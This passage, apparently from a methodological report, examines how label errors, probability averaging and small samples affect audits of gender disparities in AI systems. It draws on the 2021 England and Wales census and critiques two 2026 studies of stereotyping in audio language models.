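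The obvious objection to Quaresmini and Zanotti's design is that a company could ask users their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti largely accept that the design makes the software slower and less automatic, and they think fairness justifies this. They start from the fact that companies already use these classifiers, without defending the practice. But they don't explain why a company willing to wait five seconds for a correction shouldn't use that time to ask, which would spare transgender users from seeing a wrong guess first.

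Someone could also lie to gain an advantage. For example, a man could "correct" his label to use a parking space reserved for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti would prevent this by allowing gender classifiers only where the label doesn't decide who gets a service or benefit. That would rule out the check used by the women-only app in *Tickle v Giggle*, but a clothing website could still use a classifier to choose which section to show first.

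For an audit, the main weakness is that silence counts as agreement. A user may miss the message, read slowly, or not want to type "non-binary" while a colleague is watching. The final column then mixes users' own answers with the machine's unchecked guesses, which are likely to be wrong most often for transgender and nonbinary users. An auditor could tell answers from guesses if the machine's label, the user's response and whether the user responded were stored in separate fields.

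### Giving no label

Some companies have stopped their products from labelling gender. In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would tag people in images as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the part of its Azure Face service that estimated gender, age and emotional state, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Three years later, *Fairness through Feedback* still described gender classification as a standard feature of commercial systems.

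OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists gender identity among the traits that the model should refuse to infer from a speaker's voice. The wording doesn't clearly forbid the model from saying that a voice sounds male. When *Voice or Stereotype?* asked five models for one word describing a speaker's gender, each, including GPT-4o's audio version, gave a usable answer for at least 161 of 180 clips.

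Common Voice has made a similar choice about its data. About 78% of the speakers in its 2026 English release have clips with no gender label. In the Mozilla forum post *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, cTatu proposed filling such gaps with a small classifier that would run in each volunteer's browser and let the volunteer overrule it. The project replied that it would not classify existing recordings because the speakers had not consented. Its licence allows others to do so, though the project urged them to consider the ethics first. cTatu had also noticed that some volunteers let their partners record from the same account, so even a self-declared label can be attached to someone else's voice.

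Removing a label protects people from being mislabeled, but it also makes disparities harder to measure. A researcher who used Google's tags to count women in news photographs would have needed another method after 2020.

Some systems can't simply leave gender out, because the language they write in requires it, but they can sometimes rephrase to avoid it. In one talk, a woman says that a skiing accident "paralyzed me". The Italian reference translation uses the feminine "paralizzata", but the systems built by Gaido and colleagues wrote "mi paralizzò", which is correct for a speaker of any gender.

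### Keeping comparisons between the sexes possible

People who want researchers to record sex may object to all these alternatives because nobody can calculate whether a program works worse for female people if a dataset replaces male and female with five identities or a femininity score. In Common Voice, for example, Mozilla records sex and gender in one column, although its announcement says they are different, so "Male/Masculine" may describe a speaker's body, identity or style. The effect on averages is tiny while only 28 speakers have chosen "transgender" or "non-binary", but a researcher studying how male and female anatomy affect speech recognition can't be sure that the column describes anatomy.

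The usual reply is that a dataset can have several columns. The three invented speakers might appear like this:

| Field | Anna | Bea, after coaching | Casey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | Female | Male | Male |
| Gender identity | Woman | Woman | Nonbinary |
| Femininity percentage | 40% | 80% | 3% |
| Average pitch | 140 Hz | 180 Hz | 105 Hz |
| Preferred form in translations | Feminine | Feminine | Neutral where possible |

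With these fields, an auditor can compare people by sex without treating Bea's identity as a mistake, and compare women with men by gender identity without losing the data on sex. The auditor can then use the score and the pitch to help explain any gap.

The reply is less convincing about data collection. Sullivan and Navarro disagree about whether researchers should routinely ask for sex at birth, and adding columns doesn't settle that, because Bea would still have to disclose hers. A row with this much detail could also identify her to a colleague even without her name. Five columns allow at least five comparisons, so a company could publish whichever shows the smallest gap. Auditors can guard against this by naming the main comparison before they see the results.

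## Calculating with wrong labels and small groups

Some labels will be wrong however the auditor gets them. The effect of these errors on a measured disparity depends mainly on whether they are related to the outcome. They can hide a gap, exaggerate it or reverse it. When a group is very small, even rare errors can result in more people being wrongly labeled as members than there are actual members.

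### Mistakes that shrink the gap

Suppose a voice assistant fails on 20% of women's requests and 10% of men's, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor sorts the speakers into two groups, and 95% of the people in each group truly belong there. Suppose too that the mistakes are unrelated to how well the assistant works, so that women in the wrong group have the same 20% failure rate as other women, and misplaced men the same 10% as other men. The auditor would then find:

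failure rate of the group labelled women = 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 10% = 19.5%

failure rate of the group labelled men = 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

The measured gap is 9 points. To get the general rule, let *a* be the share of people labelled women who are women, *b* the share of people labelled men who are men, and *W* and *M* the true rates for women and men. The group labelled women has a rate of *aW* + (1 − *a*)*M*, and the group labelled men has a rate of *bM* + (1 − *b*)*W*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

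measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*W* − *M*)

The multiplier is 1 when labels are perfect and 0 when they are random. *ℓBISG* (2026), which presents a method for estimating race from names and places, expresses the same rule as a bias equal to the true gap times the total misclassification rate, with the opposite sign. Here the true gap is 10 points and the rate is 10%, so the gap the auditor measures is 1 point too small.

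It's easy to confuse *a* and *b* with a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly, and the company's customers are 1,000 women and 9,000 men. It will label 950 women and 450 men "female", so only 68% of the people with that label are women. The multiplier falls to 0.67 and a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.7 points, although the classifier is as accurate as before.

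An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can correct the measured gap by dividing it by the multiplier. Estimating *a* and *b* requires a sample of the same customers whose true labels are known. The division also widens the margin of error. With a multiplier of 0.67, the margin becomes one and a half times as wide, before counting any uncertainty about *a* and *b*.

### When the mistakes follow the outcome

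Voice audits often break the assumption behind this rule. In the earlier dictation example, 90 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men had higher voices, and the program got 12.5% of words wrong for higher voices and 7.5% for lower ones. A classifier that labeled every higher voice "female" and every lower voice "male" would have *a* = *b* = 0.9, so under the rule, the true gap of 4 points should shrink to 3.2. But the auditor would measure a gap of 5 points. The women labeled "male" are those with lower voices, and the program has the same error rate for them as for men with lower voices, so moving them to the male group widens the measured gap.

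The classifier and the dictation program respond to the same sound. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) warns of a similar problem in lending, where analysts estimate race partly from addresses and then use the estimates to test whether ZIP codes stand in for race. The paper's correction for imperfect labels fails in that case because the feature being tested helped produce the labels.

An apparent label error is sometimes not an error. Suppose a hiring system processes recorded interviews with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, defined by gender identity. Listeners would hear 900 of the women and 50 of the men as women. The system marks down 30% of the people heard as women and 10% of everyone else.

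| Sorted by | Women marked down | Men marked down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 17 points |
| Perceived gender | 285 of 950 (30%) | 105 of 1,050 (10%) | 20 points |

Both gaps are correct, but they measure different things. The 20-point gap is the difference in how the system treats people according to how they sound, and the 17-point gap is the resulting difference between women and men. An auditor who used listeners' labels to estimate the gap by identity would overstate it by 3 points, and one who used people's own answers to estimate the effect of sounding like a woman would understate it by 3 points.

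The correction makes the estimate worse here. An auditor who treats the listeners' labels as faulty records of identity would find that 94.7% of the people heard as women are women and 90.5% of the others are men. Dividing the uncorrected 20 points by the multiplier, 0.852, gives 23.5 points, which is further from 17. The correction fails because the system acts on how people sound, so the listeners' "errors" are closely related to the outcome.

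Dong and Wang classify the use of self-reported gender identity to measure discrimination by online recruiters as legitimate but invalid. "Invalid" seems too strong for this example, since the auditor would still find 17 of the 20 points. The word would fit better if many more people were perceived as a gender other than their own.

### Averaging probabilities instead of choosing labels

Most classifiers produce a probability before they produce a label. An auditor can use the probability instead of the label, so that a speaker with a 0.9 probability of being a woman adds 0.9 to the count of women and 0.1 to the count of men. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the speakers given a probability of 0.9 are women.

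In the dictation example, a calibrated score based on pitch would be 0.9 for higher voices and 0.1 for lower ones. The estimated error rate for women is then 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 12%, and for men it is 8%. The estimated gap is therefore 4 points, which matches the true gap, whereas hard labels gave 5 points.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when this succeeds. They wanted to explain why estimates of racial disparities in American lending, like the regulator's car-loan figures described earlier, tended to be too high. In one of their hypothetical examples, a lender approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of applicants belong to the advantaged group, and none from a poor one, where 30% do. The true gap between the groups' approval rates is 40 percentage points, but it appears to be 100 if everyone is labelled by their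 neighbourhood's majority group.

Averaging gives the right answer if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If women do worse than men with the same score, averaging understates the gap, because it spreads the women's extra errors over both groups. If the disadvantaged group does better than others with the same score, averaging overstates the gap. In the table's second row, averaging understates the gap. The program gets 14% of words wrong for higher-voiced women and 12% for higher-voiced men, and 9% for lower-voiced women and 7% for lower-voiced men. In the last row, averaging overstates the gap because the lender, another from Chen and colleagues, favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood.

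| Case | True gap | Hard labels | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, only pitch matters | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Dictation, women also do worse at the same pitch | 6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Lender, only neighbourhood matters | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender, disadvantaged group favoured within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

Averaging was closer in three of the four cases, but hard labels were slightly closer in the second row. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that hard labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while averaging understated them. An auditor who calculates both can't assume that the true value lies between the two results, since both methods overshoot in the last row.

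Averaging scores can also mislead if the scores are poorly calibrated. A score for being female that is calibrated on equal numbers of women and men will be too high for customers who are mostly men. Many voice classifiers also give nearly everyone a score close to 0 or 1, so averaging the scores gives almost the same result as counting labels. A score calibrated against listeners' answers isn't calibrated against identity. The toy voice classifier described earlier gave Bea a 99.3% probability of being male before her coaching, so averaging would count her almost entirely as a man. Dong and Wang recommend continuous scores for group totals but note that the benefit depends on calibration, which auditors can check by collecting real answers.

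Hard labels do the most damage to small groups. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial file of American voters that labelled each person with their most likely race. In North Carolina, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people Black than had described themselves as Black. Dong and colleagues attribute 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall to poor calibration and the other 11.9 to choosing the most likely label. If 40% of the people with a certain name and address are Black and 60% are white, this rule labels all of them white. Even a perfectly calibrated model has this problem unless it can identify everyone's race with certainty.

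The effect is large for rarer groups. In a test on 981,288 voters, *STRATA* (2025) found 26,130 people in the leftover category "Other", but hard labels put only 2,509 there. Adding up the probabilities instead brought every group's estimated share to within half a percentage point of its true share.

A correct headcount doesn't guarantee a correct disparity, though. Suppose 1% of a company's customers are nonbinary and a model has no other information, so it gives every customer a 1% chance of being nonbinary. Adding up these scores produces the right number of nonbinary customers. But the estimated error rate for nonbinary customers is the same as the average for all customers, so the auditor will find no gap even if the program makes far more errors for nonbinary customers.

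Leaving out uncertain cases can also bias the results. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models that guessed voters' race from their names. One, Anthropic's Haiku, tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, and its labels overstated the age gap between white and Black voters by 6 years. Using another tool to fill in the missing labels cut the error to about a tenth of a year. Two other models also overstated the gap, while all the traditional tools understated it, so an auditor can't assume that hard labels will understate a gap. In a voice audit, dropping clips that a classifier scores as ambiguous would remove people with in-between voices, and dictation programs may work worst for them.

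### When half of a small group is there by mistake

Asking people directly avoids the classifier but not the mistakes. Suppose that 0.5% of people belong to a group, 95% of them tick its box on a form, and 0.5% of everyone else ticks it by accident. Among 100,000 people, the numbers are:

| | People | Tick the box |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 500 | 475 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | about 498 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 973 |

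About 51% of the ticks are wrong, although 99.5% of people answered correctly. If only 0.1% of non-members ticked by accident, the wrong share would fall to 17%. Persuading the last 5% of members to tick would reduce it by less.

The rule for label errors applies here too. With *a* at about 0.49 and *b* almost 1, the multiplier is 0.49, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 5. This holds only if the people who tick the box by accident are otherwise typical. If they aren't, the group's results will partly reflect the traits of people who find the form confusing.

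### The 2021 census of England and Wales

This seems to have happened in a real census. In 2021, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked everyone aged 16 or over in England and Wales, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People who ticked "No" could write in their gender identity. About 262,000 people, or 0.54%, ticked "No", and the ONS counted them as transgender.

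Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, thought the results implausible. He explains in *Counting transgender people in Britain* that they conflicted with referrals to gender clinics and with the signatures on a pro-transgender petition. The places with the highest shares included Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many people's first language isn't English. He concluded that people had misunderstood the question and declared by mistake that their identity differed from their sex.

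Scotland's 2022 census provided a useful comparison. It asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?", and gave a definition and examples. Figures from ONS (2025) show where the two censuses diverge:

| Main language and ability in English | Counted as transgender, England and Wales | Counted as transgender, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
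| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Another language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

The rates are almost identical among people whose main language is English. If everyone else in England and Wales had answered at the Scottish rate, they would have given about 48,000 fewer "No" answers, and the overall figure would have been 0.44%, the same as Scotland's. This calculation is rough because the two populations and questions differ. But 48,000 people are only about one adult in a thousand, so a very small proportion of adults misunderstanding the question could have added almost a quarter to the count.

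ONS also sorted the "No" answers by how clear they were. Only 32% had clear support, such as "non-binary" written in the box. Another 45% had no written answer, and 23% had a written gender that matched the answer to the sex question, such as "man" from a person who ticked "male". Not all of the doubtful 68% are errors, because a transgender man might well tick "male" and write "man", and plenty of people leave optional boxes empty. But ONS linked some of the answers to birth registrations and confirmed that the census had counted some people as transgender by mistake, though it couldn't tell how many.

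The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the official watchdog, found in its *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) that the question had not worked as intended, and agreed to ONS's request to withdraw the figures' accreditation. It criticised ONS as defensive but found no evidence for the accusation that interest groups had captured ONS. OSR adds that anyone collecting data on a small population should consider "false positives", people counted in a group by mistake.

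Biggs says the census inflated the transgender population. ONS had replied that it couldn't say whether the total was too high or too low, because 2.9 million people, 11 times as many as ticked "No", had skipped the question. If 1% of them were transgender, that would add 29,000 people. There is strong evidence that many "No" answers were mistakes, but that alone doesn't prove the total is too high. OSR judged that "1 in 200" was "not likely to be materially misleading" as a national figure, since other sources give similar numbers. It didn't extend that judgment to all the detailed breakdowns.

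The errors did more harm there. In England and Wales, people counted as transgender were more likely than others to have no qualifications, while the Scottish census found the opposite. Under the rule above, errors can only shrink a gap, so if they reversed this one, they must have been related to qualifications. Limited English could produce that link. Biggs found another reversal, in sexual orientation. Most people the ONS counted as transgender were heterosexual, but the great majority of those who identified as trans in Scotland were not. He also objects to a medical article that used a survey with the same question to claim that transgender people have three times the average risk of dementia. People with dementia may be more likely to misread the question, which could create such a link on its own.

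Some comparisons hold even when some labels may be wrong. ONS recalculated its results assuming that anywhere from none to all of the doubtful answers were wrong. The share counted as transgender ranged from 0.63% to 1.00% among people aged 16 to 24, and from 0.08% to 0.47% among those aged 45 to 54. The younger group's share is therefore higher even if all of its doubtful answers were wrong and none of the older group's were. An AI auditor can run the same kind of check by moving doubtful speakers in and out of a group and seeing whether the disparity remains.

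### What thirty speakers can show

Correct labels don't help much if there are too few of them. Suppose an auditor gives one spoken command to each of 30 nonbinary people, and the assistant fails for six of them, or 20%. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies, is:

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) = 20% ± 14.3 points

So the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 34%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from about 10% to 37%. If the rate for men is 10%, the assistant might be failing nonbinary people three times as often as men, or about equally often. Testing each person on 100 commands would measure the failure rate for those 30 people more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well they represent other nonbinary people.

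Halving the margin of error requires four times as many speakers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 10%, an auditor needs about 200 speakers in each group. If half the speakers in the smaller group were placed there by mistake, the apparent difference would shrink to about 5 points, and the auditor would need nearly 700 in each group.

Published comparisons fall far short of these numbers. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* compared speech recognition errors for Common Voice's "other" speakers with errors for men, but it had only 8 "other" speakers in Catalan, 17 in German, 19 in French, 33 in English and 42 in Spanish. The gaps it reports are relative, so the 52.8 for Meta's Seamless system in Catalan means that the error rate for "other" speakers was 52.8% higher than men's. If men's rate were 10%, the rate for "other" speakers would be about 15%.

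The study's significance test doesn't make up for such small groups. For each comparison, the researchers randomly drew 40% of the smaller group's recordings, repeated this 1,000 times and tested whether the averages differed. The Catalan group had eight recordings, so each draw contained about three. Repeating the draw can make a gap between averages look statistically secure, but it adds no information about other speakers.

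Accidental answers could also matter here. The English data included 2,738 men and women. If another 0.5% had chosen "other" by mistake, they would make up about 14 of the 33 speakers in that group. Nobody knows whether this happened, but it would bring the group's error rate closer to everyone else's.

The results still justify further study, since seven of the ten gaps favoured men by more than 4%, but they aren't good estimates of how much worse the systems perform for any particular group. Even between women and men, where the study had many more speakers, the direction of the gap changed with the language and dataset.

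The newer collections described earlier would help only a little. With the 28 transgender and nonbinary speakers in Common Voice's 2026 English release, a 20% failure rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With the roughly 80 in Casual Conversations v2, it would be about 9. If 0.5% of the public belongs to a group, a random sample would need about 40,000 people to include 200 members. Recruiting through transgender and nonbinary organisations would be far cheaper, and hardly anyone would end up in such a study by ticking the wrong box. But the volunteers might differ from people who have no contact with those organisations, including in how much they have trained their voices.

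## Judging finished audits: two 2026 studies of voice AI

An audio language model takes in sound directly, so it can respond to a speaker's voice as well as the words. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this leads models to stereotype speakers. In March, Holtermann and colleagues reported that several models linked women's voices with stereotypically female jobs and adjectives. They also surveyed 1,000 people about voice AI. In September, *Voice or Stereotype?* reported that models often got a speaker's gender wrong when the topic suggested the other gender.

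The labels in these studies came from different places and describe different things:

| Check | Holtermann and colleagues, voice test | Holtermann and colleagues, survey | *Voice or Stereotype?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm claimed | Models stereotype people because of their voices | Women avoid voice AI that infers personal traits | Models misgender people because of what they talk about |
| Variable named | Self-identified gender and perceived gender | Sex | Gender of the voice |
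| Variable measured | The gender label on each clip | The sex in a recruitment profile | The gender a synthetic voice is meant to convey |
| Source of the labels | Three existing speech collections | Prolific | A catalogue of voices, checked with two classifiers |
| Groups left out | Transgender speakers as a separate group, nonbinary speakers | The same groups | Real speakers, and voices that don't clearly sound male or female |
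| What the result supports | Some models treat women's and men's voices differently | Women are more hesitant than men on average | The topic can change the gender a model attributes to the same voice |

### Stereotyped choices about a voice

Holtermann and colleagues tested eight models on 1,370 clips. They paired the clips so that a woman and a man of similar age and accent spoke the same words in recordings of similar length. For each clip, a model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional". With 12 pairs of jobs and three wordings of each question, each model made 49,320 choices about jobs, and it made the same number about adjectives. The team used US labour statistics to decide which job in each pair counted as stereotypically female.

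Because the words were the same, an overall difference between women and men had to come from the sound of the recordings. The team measured it with a log odds ratio. Suppose a model hears 1,000 clips of men and 1,000 of women and makes these invented choices:

| Speakers | "Lawyer" | "Legal assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 400 |
| Women | 450 | 550 |

The odds of "lawyer" are 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 for men and 450 ÷ 550 = 0.82 for women. Dividing one by the other gives 1.83, and the log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of that number:

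log odds ratio = ln[(600 × 550) ÷ (450 × 400)] = ln 1.83 = 0.61

A positive score means the choices follow the stereotype, a negative score means they go against it, and zero means the model treats both groups alike. A model that chooses "lawyer" for 90% of men and 90% of women scores zero, so a general tendency to choose one word doesn't count as bias. But the score doesn't show the size of the gap in percentage points. The invented model chooses "lawyer" for 60% of men and 45% of women, but a model that chose it for 98% of men and 96.4% of women would also score about 0.6.

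Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for jobs, 0.63. If it chose both kinds of job equally often overall, this score would mean it gave the stereotypically male job to about 58% of men and 42% of women. Three models (Voxtral, Llama-Omni and MERaLiON-2) showed no significant effect for jobs or adjectives.

The team then gave four of the models the same words as text, after a common man's or woman's name. These are the log odds ratios:

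| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies discrimination. They report average increases of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for jobs, but their table has the two figures swapped. The conclusion fits Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Qwen2-Audio, but not GPT-4o Audio. For jobs, that model showed a much stronger effect from names than from voices, and its small difference for adjectives was not significant. OpenAI's safety training may have made the model cautious about voices without affecting how it treats names. The test also differed slightly for this model, which needed an audio file even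 in the text condition, so the team gave it a silent one.

A name and a voice are different cues, and a model may respond more to whichever is clearer. The comparison therefore doesn't show what changes when the same person switches from typing to talking. Many people who type to a chatbot give no name, so for them the change could be larger than the difference in the table.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the significance tests for the voice results treat the 36 job choices for each clip as independent. If those choices were perfectly correlated, the margins would be six times as wide. In that case, the job results for Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Qwen2-Audio would still be significant, but the small effects for GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 would not.

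Holtermann and colleagues also found that the models best at identifying gender from a voice stereotyped the most, and they conclude that this ability drives the discrimination. Some connection is unavoidable, because a model that can't tell women's voices from men's can't treat them differently. But they compared only seven models, which also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that better recognition causes stereotyping.

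Real users rarely ask a chatbot whether they sound like a lawyer or a legal assistant. The forced choice shows which way a model leans, but not how often it would produce a stereotype unprompted. *AHELM* (2025), a set of tests for audio language models, also uses paired jobs with synthetic male and female voices but lets the model answer "unclear". A model could reasonably give that answer every time and still lean towards a stereotype when forced to pick.

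Holtermann's team partly addressed this by playing two matched clips and asking models to write a short profile of each speaker. Gemini Pro used "authoritative" and "analytical" more often for men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" more often for women. These words came from the model, although the team still asked it to assign the two speakers contrasting roles, such as leader and supporter.

### Which gender the labels describe

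Holtermann and colleagues call the speakers "self-identified" women and men, but 400 of the 1,370 clips (29%) came from text-to-speech software. A synthetic voice has no sex or gender identity, so its label can only describe how it is meant to sound or how it sounds to listeners.

They also write that matching the clips isolates perceived gender. Perceived gender is the right variable because the models received only sound, but the team used the existing labels instead of listeners' judgments. This probably did little harm. When asked to identify the speaker's gender, Gemini Pro agreed with the labels for 99% of both women's and men's clips, so nearly all the voices seem to have sounded as labelled. If 1% of the labels in each group were wrong, a measured gap would typically shrink by only about 2% of its size.

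The finding about women's and men's voices therefore doesn't depend on which kind of gender the labels record. But it can't show how a model would treat Bea, the invented transgender woman, before and after voice coaching, or whether it would treat a nonbinary speaker differently from a man with a similar voice. A separate result for the 970 human recordings would show whether the synthetic voices made the effect larger or smaller.

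### A survey that used sex

Holtermann and colleagues took each survey participant's sex from Prolific. They call sex "the theoretically appropriate variable" because it is the main biological influence on the voice. But they recorded no voices for the survey, which asked whether people would stop using voice input if they learned that a chatbot inferred traits such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its answers.

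Women may expect such a system to treat a female voice worse. The other influences on attitude surveys described earlier, such as upbringing and fear of being misgendered, also apply here. Sex was a defensible choice for comparing women with men, but not because of vocal anatomy.

Men's odds of giving a more hesitant answer were 35% lower than women's, after the team allowed for age, chatbot use and interest in voice input. There is much weaker support for the further claim that privacy concerns hold back women who are interested in voice features. Among 93 infrequent chatbot users who were willing to adopt voice, 29 were also concerned about having personal traits inferred. The published ratio implies that 16 of these 29 were women and 13 were men.

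The team asked 540 of the 1,000 participants for their gender identity, and 98.9% gave one that matched their recorded sex, which leaves about six people. Reclassifying those six could change the results only a little, even in an extreme case. Take these invented figures, in which 135 of 270 females (50%) and 108 of 270 males (40%) would avoid voice AI. If all six were in the female group, would avoid voice AI, and were moved to the male group, the figures would become 129 of 264 (48.9%) and 114 of 276 (41.3%). The gap would fall from 10 points to 7.6, and a more realistic mix of people would change it less.

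So the check supports the researchers' view that using gender identity would hardly have changed their averages. But six people are too few to show what transgender or nonbinary users think. The check also can't be used to count transgender people, because of the problem with Prolific's sex field described earlier. It doesn't apply to the voice test either, because the speakers in that test were different people.

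### Whether the pitch shift isolates pitch

Holtermann and colleagues also sorted the clips into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini Pro chose the stereotypically female job in 49.9% of answers about the lowest-pitched voices and 68.2% about the highest. All eight models showed a significant difference in the same direction, including the three that showed no significant difference between women and men.

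Pitch may reveal a pattern that two gender labels hide. But the team matched clips for words and accent only between women and men, not across the eight pitch groups. If certain sentences or recording collections were more common among the highest voices, they could have produced some of the difference.

An experiment that changes only the voice should avoid this problem. The team used software to lower the highest voices (median pitch 219 Hz) in steps towards the lowest group's median of 99 Hz, then repeated the adjective questions. As the pitch fell, the models chose fewer stereotypically female adjectives. At the step closest to 99 Hz, Gemini Pro chose them 47.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the naturally low voices.

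The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the team picked the step at which each model came nearest to its result for low voices. If a model's answers move steadily towards that result and past it, some step will be close to it. On average, the best match came at about 81% of the full reduction.

The software lowered every frequency in the recording, as Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge. The resonances therefore fell along with the pitch, and the altered clips didn't sound like the same women speaking in lower voices. The full shift, from 219 to 99 Hz, multiplies every frequency by 0.45. A vocal tract of 14.1 cm, the average for women given earlier, normally has resonances about 1,206 Hz apart. The shift would reduce that spacing to 545 Hz, which corresponds to a tract of 31 cm, almost twice the average for men.

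Because the words stayed the same, the experiment shows that changing the sound changes the models' answers, but not how much of the effect comes from pitch. The software affected the results even when it barely changed the pitch, so the team sensibly ran the unshifted clips through it too. To separate the causes, an auditor could lower the pitch while preserving the resonances, then change the resonances while preserving the pitch. Recordings of one person using different pitches and resonances, like those the voice teachers made for the Versatile Voice Dataset, would allow the same test without artificial distortion.

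Holtermann and colleagues suggest that pitch shifting could reduce bias, though they call for more research. A company that did this to users' voices would make women sound more like men. The answers might become less stereotyped, but a translation program that relied on the voice could use masculine words for more women.

### Topics that contradict the voice

*Voice or Stereotype?* kept the voices constant and varied the topics. A language model wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin. None contained a word that revealed the speaker's gender, and a reader fluent in all three languages checked them. Text-to-speech software then read each passage in a male and a female voice, producing 180 clips. The researchers asked five models whether each speaker sounded like a man or a woman.

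The percentages below show how often a model's answer contradicted the intended gender of the voice. The topic "fits" when, for example, a male voice reads a stereotypically masculine passage, and "clashes" when the same voice reads a stereotypically feminine one.

| Model | Topic fits | Neutral topic | Clashes, English | Clashes, Spanish | Clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
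| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Across the three languages, GPT-4o Audio's answers contradicted the voice in 90% of the clips whose topic clashed with it and 2% of those whose topic fit. The researchers argue that the 2% shows the model could recognize the voice and answered according to the topic anyway. However, a model that used only the topic would also do well when the two agreed. The neutral passages are a better test, and GPT-4o Audio was wrong on 29% of them, so it seems to have made only limited use of the voice. Gemini was wrong on 3%, which is stronger evidence that it could tell the voices apart and sometimes answered according to the topic instead.

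The study's summary says that every model judged gender from the content and not the voice. That is too strong for Kimi-Audio, which made no mistakes on clashing clips in English or Spanish. It is fairer to conclude that the topic influenced every model when the languages were combined, but by very different amounts. Each figure for clashing clips comes from only two voices and about 20 clips. The whole study used six voices, too few to show how the effect varies between speakers.

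The same problem appeared when models summarised a passage and had to call the speaker "he" or "she". GPT-4o Audio used "she" in 8% of summaries of masculine passages and 52% of summaries of feminine ones. An app that writes up spoken notes could make this mistake without anyone asking it to identify gender. The prompt didn't allow "they", so every summary would have used the wrong pronoun for a speaker who uses it.

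The researchers also had the models repeat passages aloud to test whether a feminine topic made the output voice more feminine, and found no reliable change. But every model answered in a fixed voice, and three had no way to change it. An audit of the output voice alone would have passed those three regardless of what they inferred about the speaker.

### Invariance and the gender of a synthetic voice

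*Voice or Stereotype?* uses invariance, not accuracy, as its main test. The model's answer shouldn't change when only the topic changes. For example, the model fails if it labels a speaker "male" when they read about engines and "female" when they read about a nursery in the same voice. An auditor can detect this failure without knowing the speaker's true gender.

A model can pass without working well. For example, a model that answered "male" every time would be perfectly invariant. GLM-4-Voice had the weakest response to topic of the five models, but it was wrong on 36% of the clips with fitting topics. Random errors can make a model look less biased because they hide its response to the topic.

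The topic can be legitimate evidence of whether a speaker is a man or a woman, but it can't justify errors on most clear voices. If 90% of nursery workers are women, a person talking about a job in a nursery is probably a woman. People use such clues too, as the small study of meaningful and nonsense speech described earlier suggests. But suppose a voice is 99 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, while the topic is nine times as likely to come from a woman. If men and women are otherwise equally common, the combined odds are 99 to 9 that the speaker is a man, a probability of about 92%. The researchers had also asked how the speaker sounded, which has little to do with the topic.

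Unlike the invariance test, the 90% and 2% figures require a correct answer for each clip. The researchers used the gender that each voice in Microsoft's Azure catalogue is meant to convey, then ran two gender classifiers, neither of which contradicted the intended gender on any of the 180 clips. This is good evidence that the voices resemble the male and female voices in the classifiers' training data. Listeners would probably agree with the intended genders too, since such classifiers mostly follow perceived gender, but a listening panel would have tested this directly.

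The check can't establish a true sex or gender identity because there is no real speaker. Nobody was misgendered in the experiment, so the 90% measures how often the model contradicted the apparent gender of the voice. It can be read as a rate of misgendering only if the model behaves the same way with real people whose identities match how they sound.

The study opens by saying that a faithful system should treat speakers as "who they sound like". By that standard, a model would be right to call Anna a man because of her low voice. The researchers are more cautious in their ethics statement, where they say that they don't endorse guessing gender from voices and that their main test doesn't assume one correct answer. The invariance test fits that position. People who define women by sex and people who define them by identity can both accept the test, because neither definition depends on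 whether someone is talking about engines.

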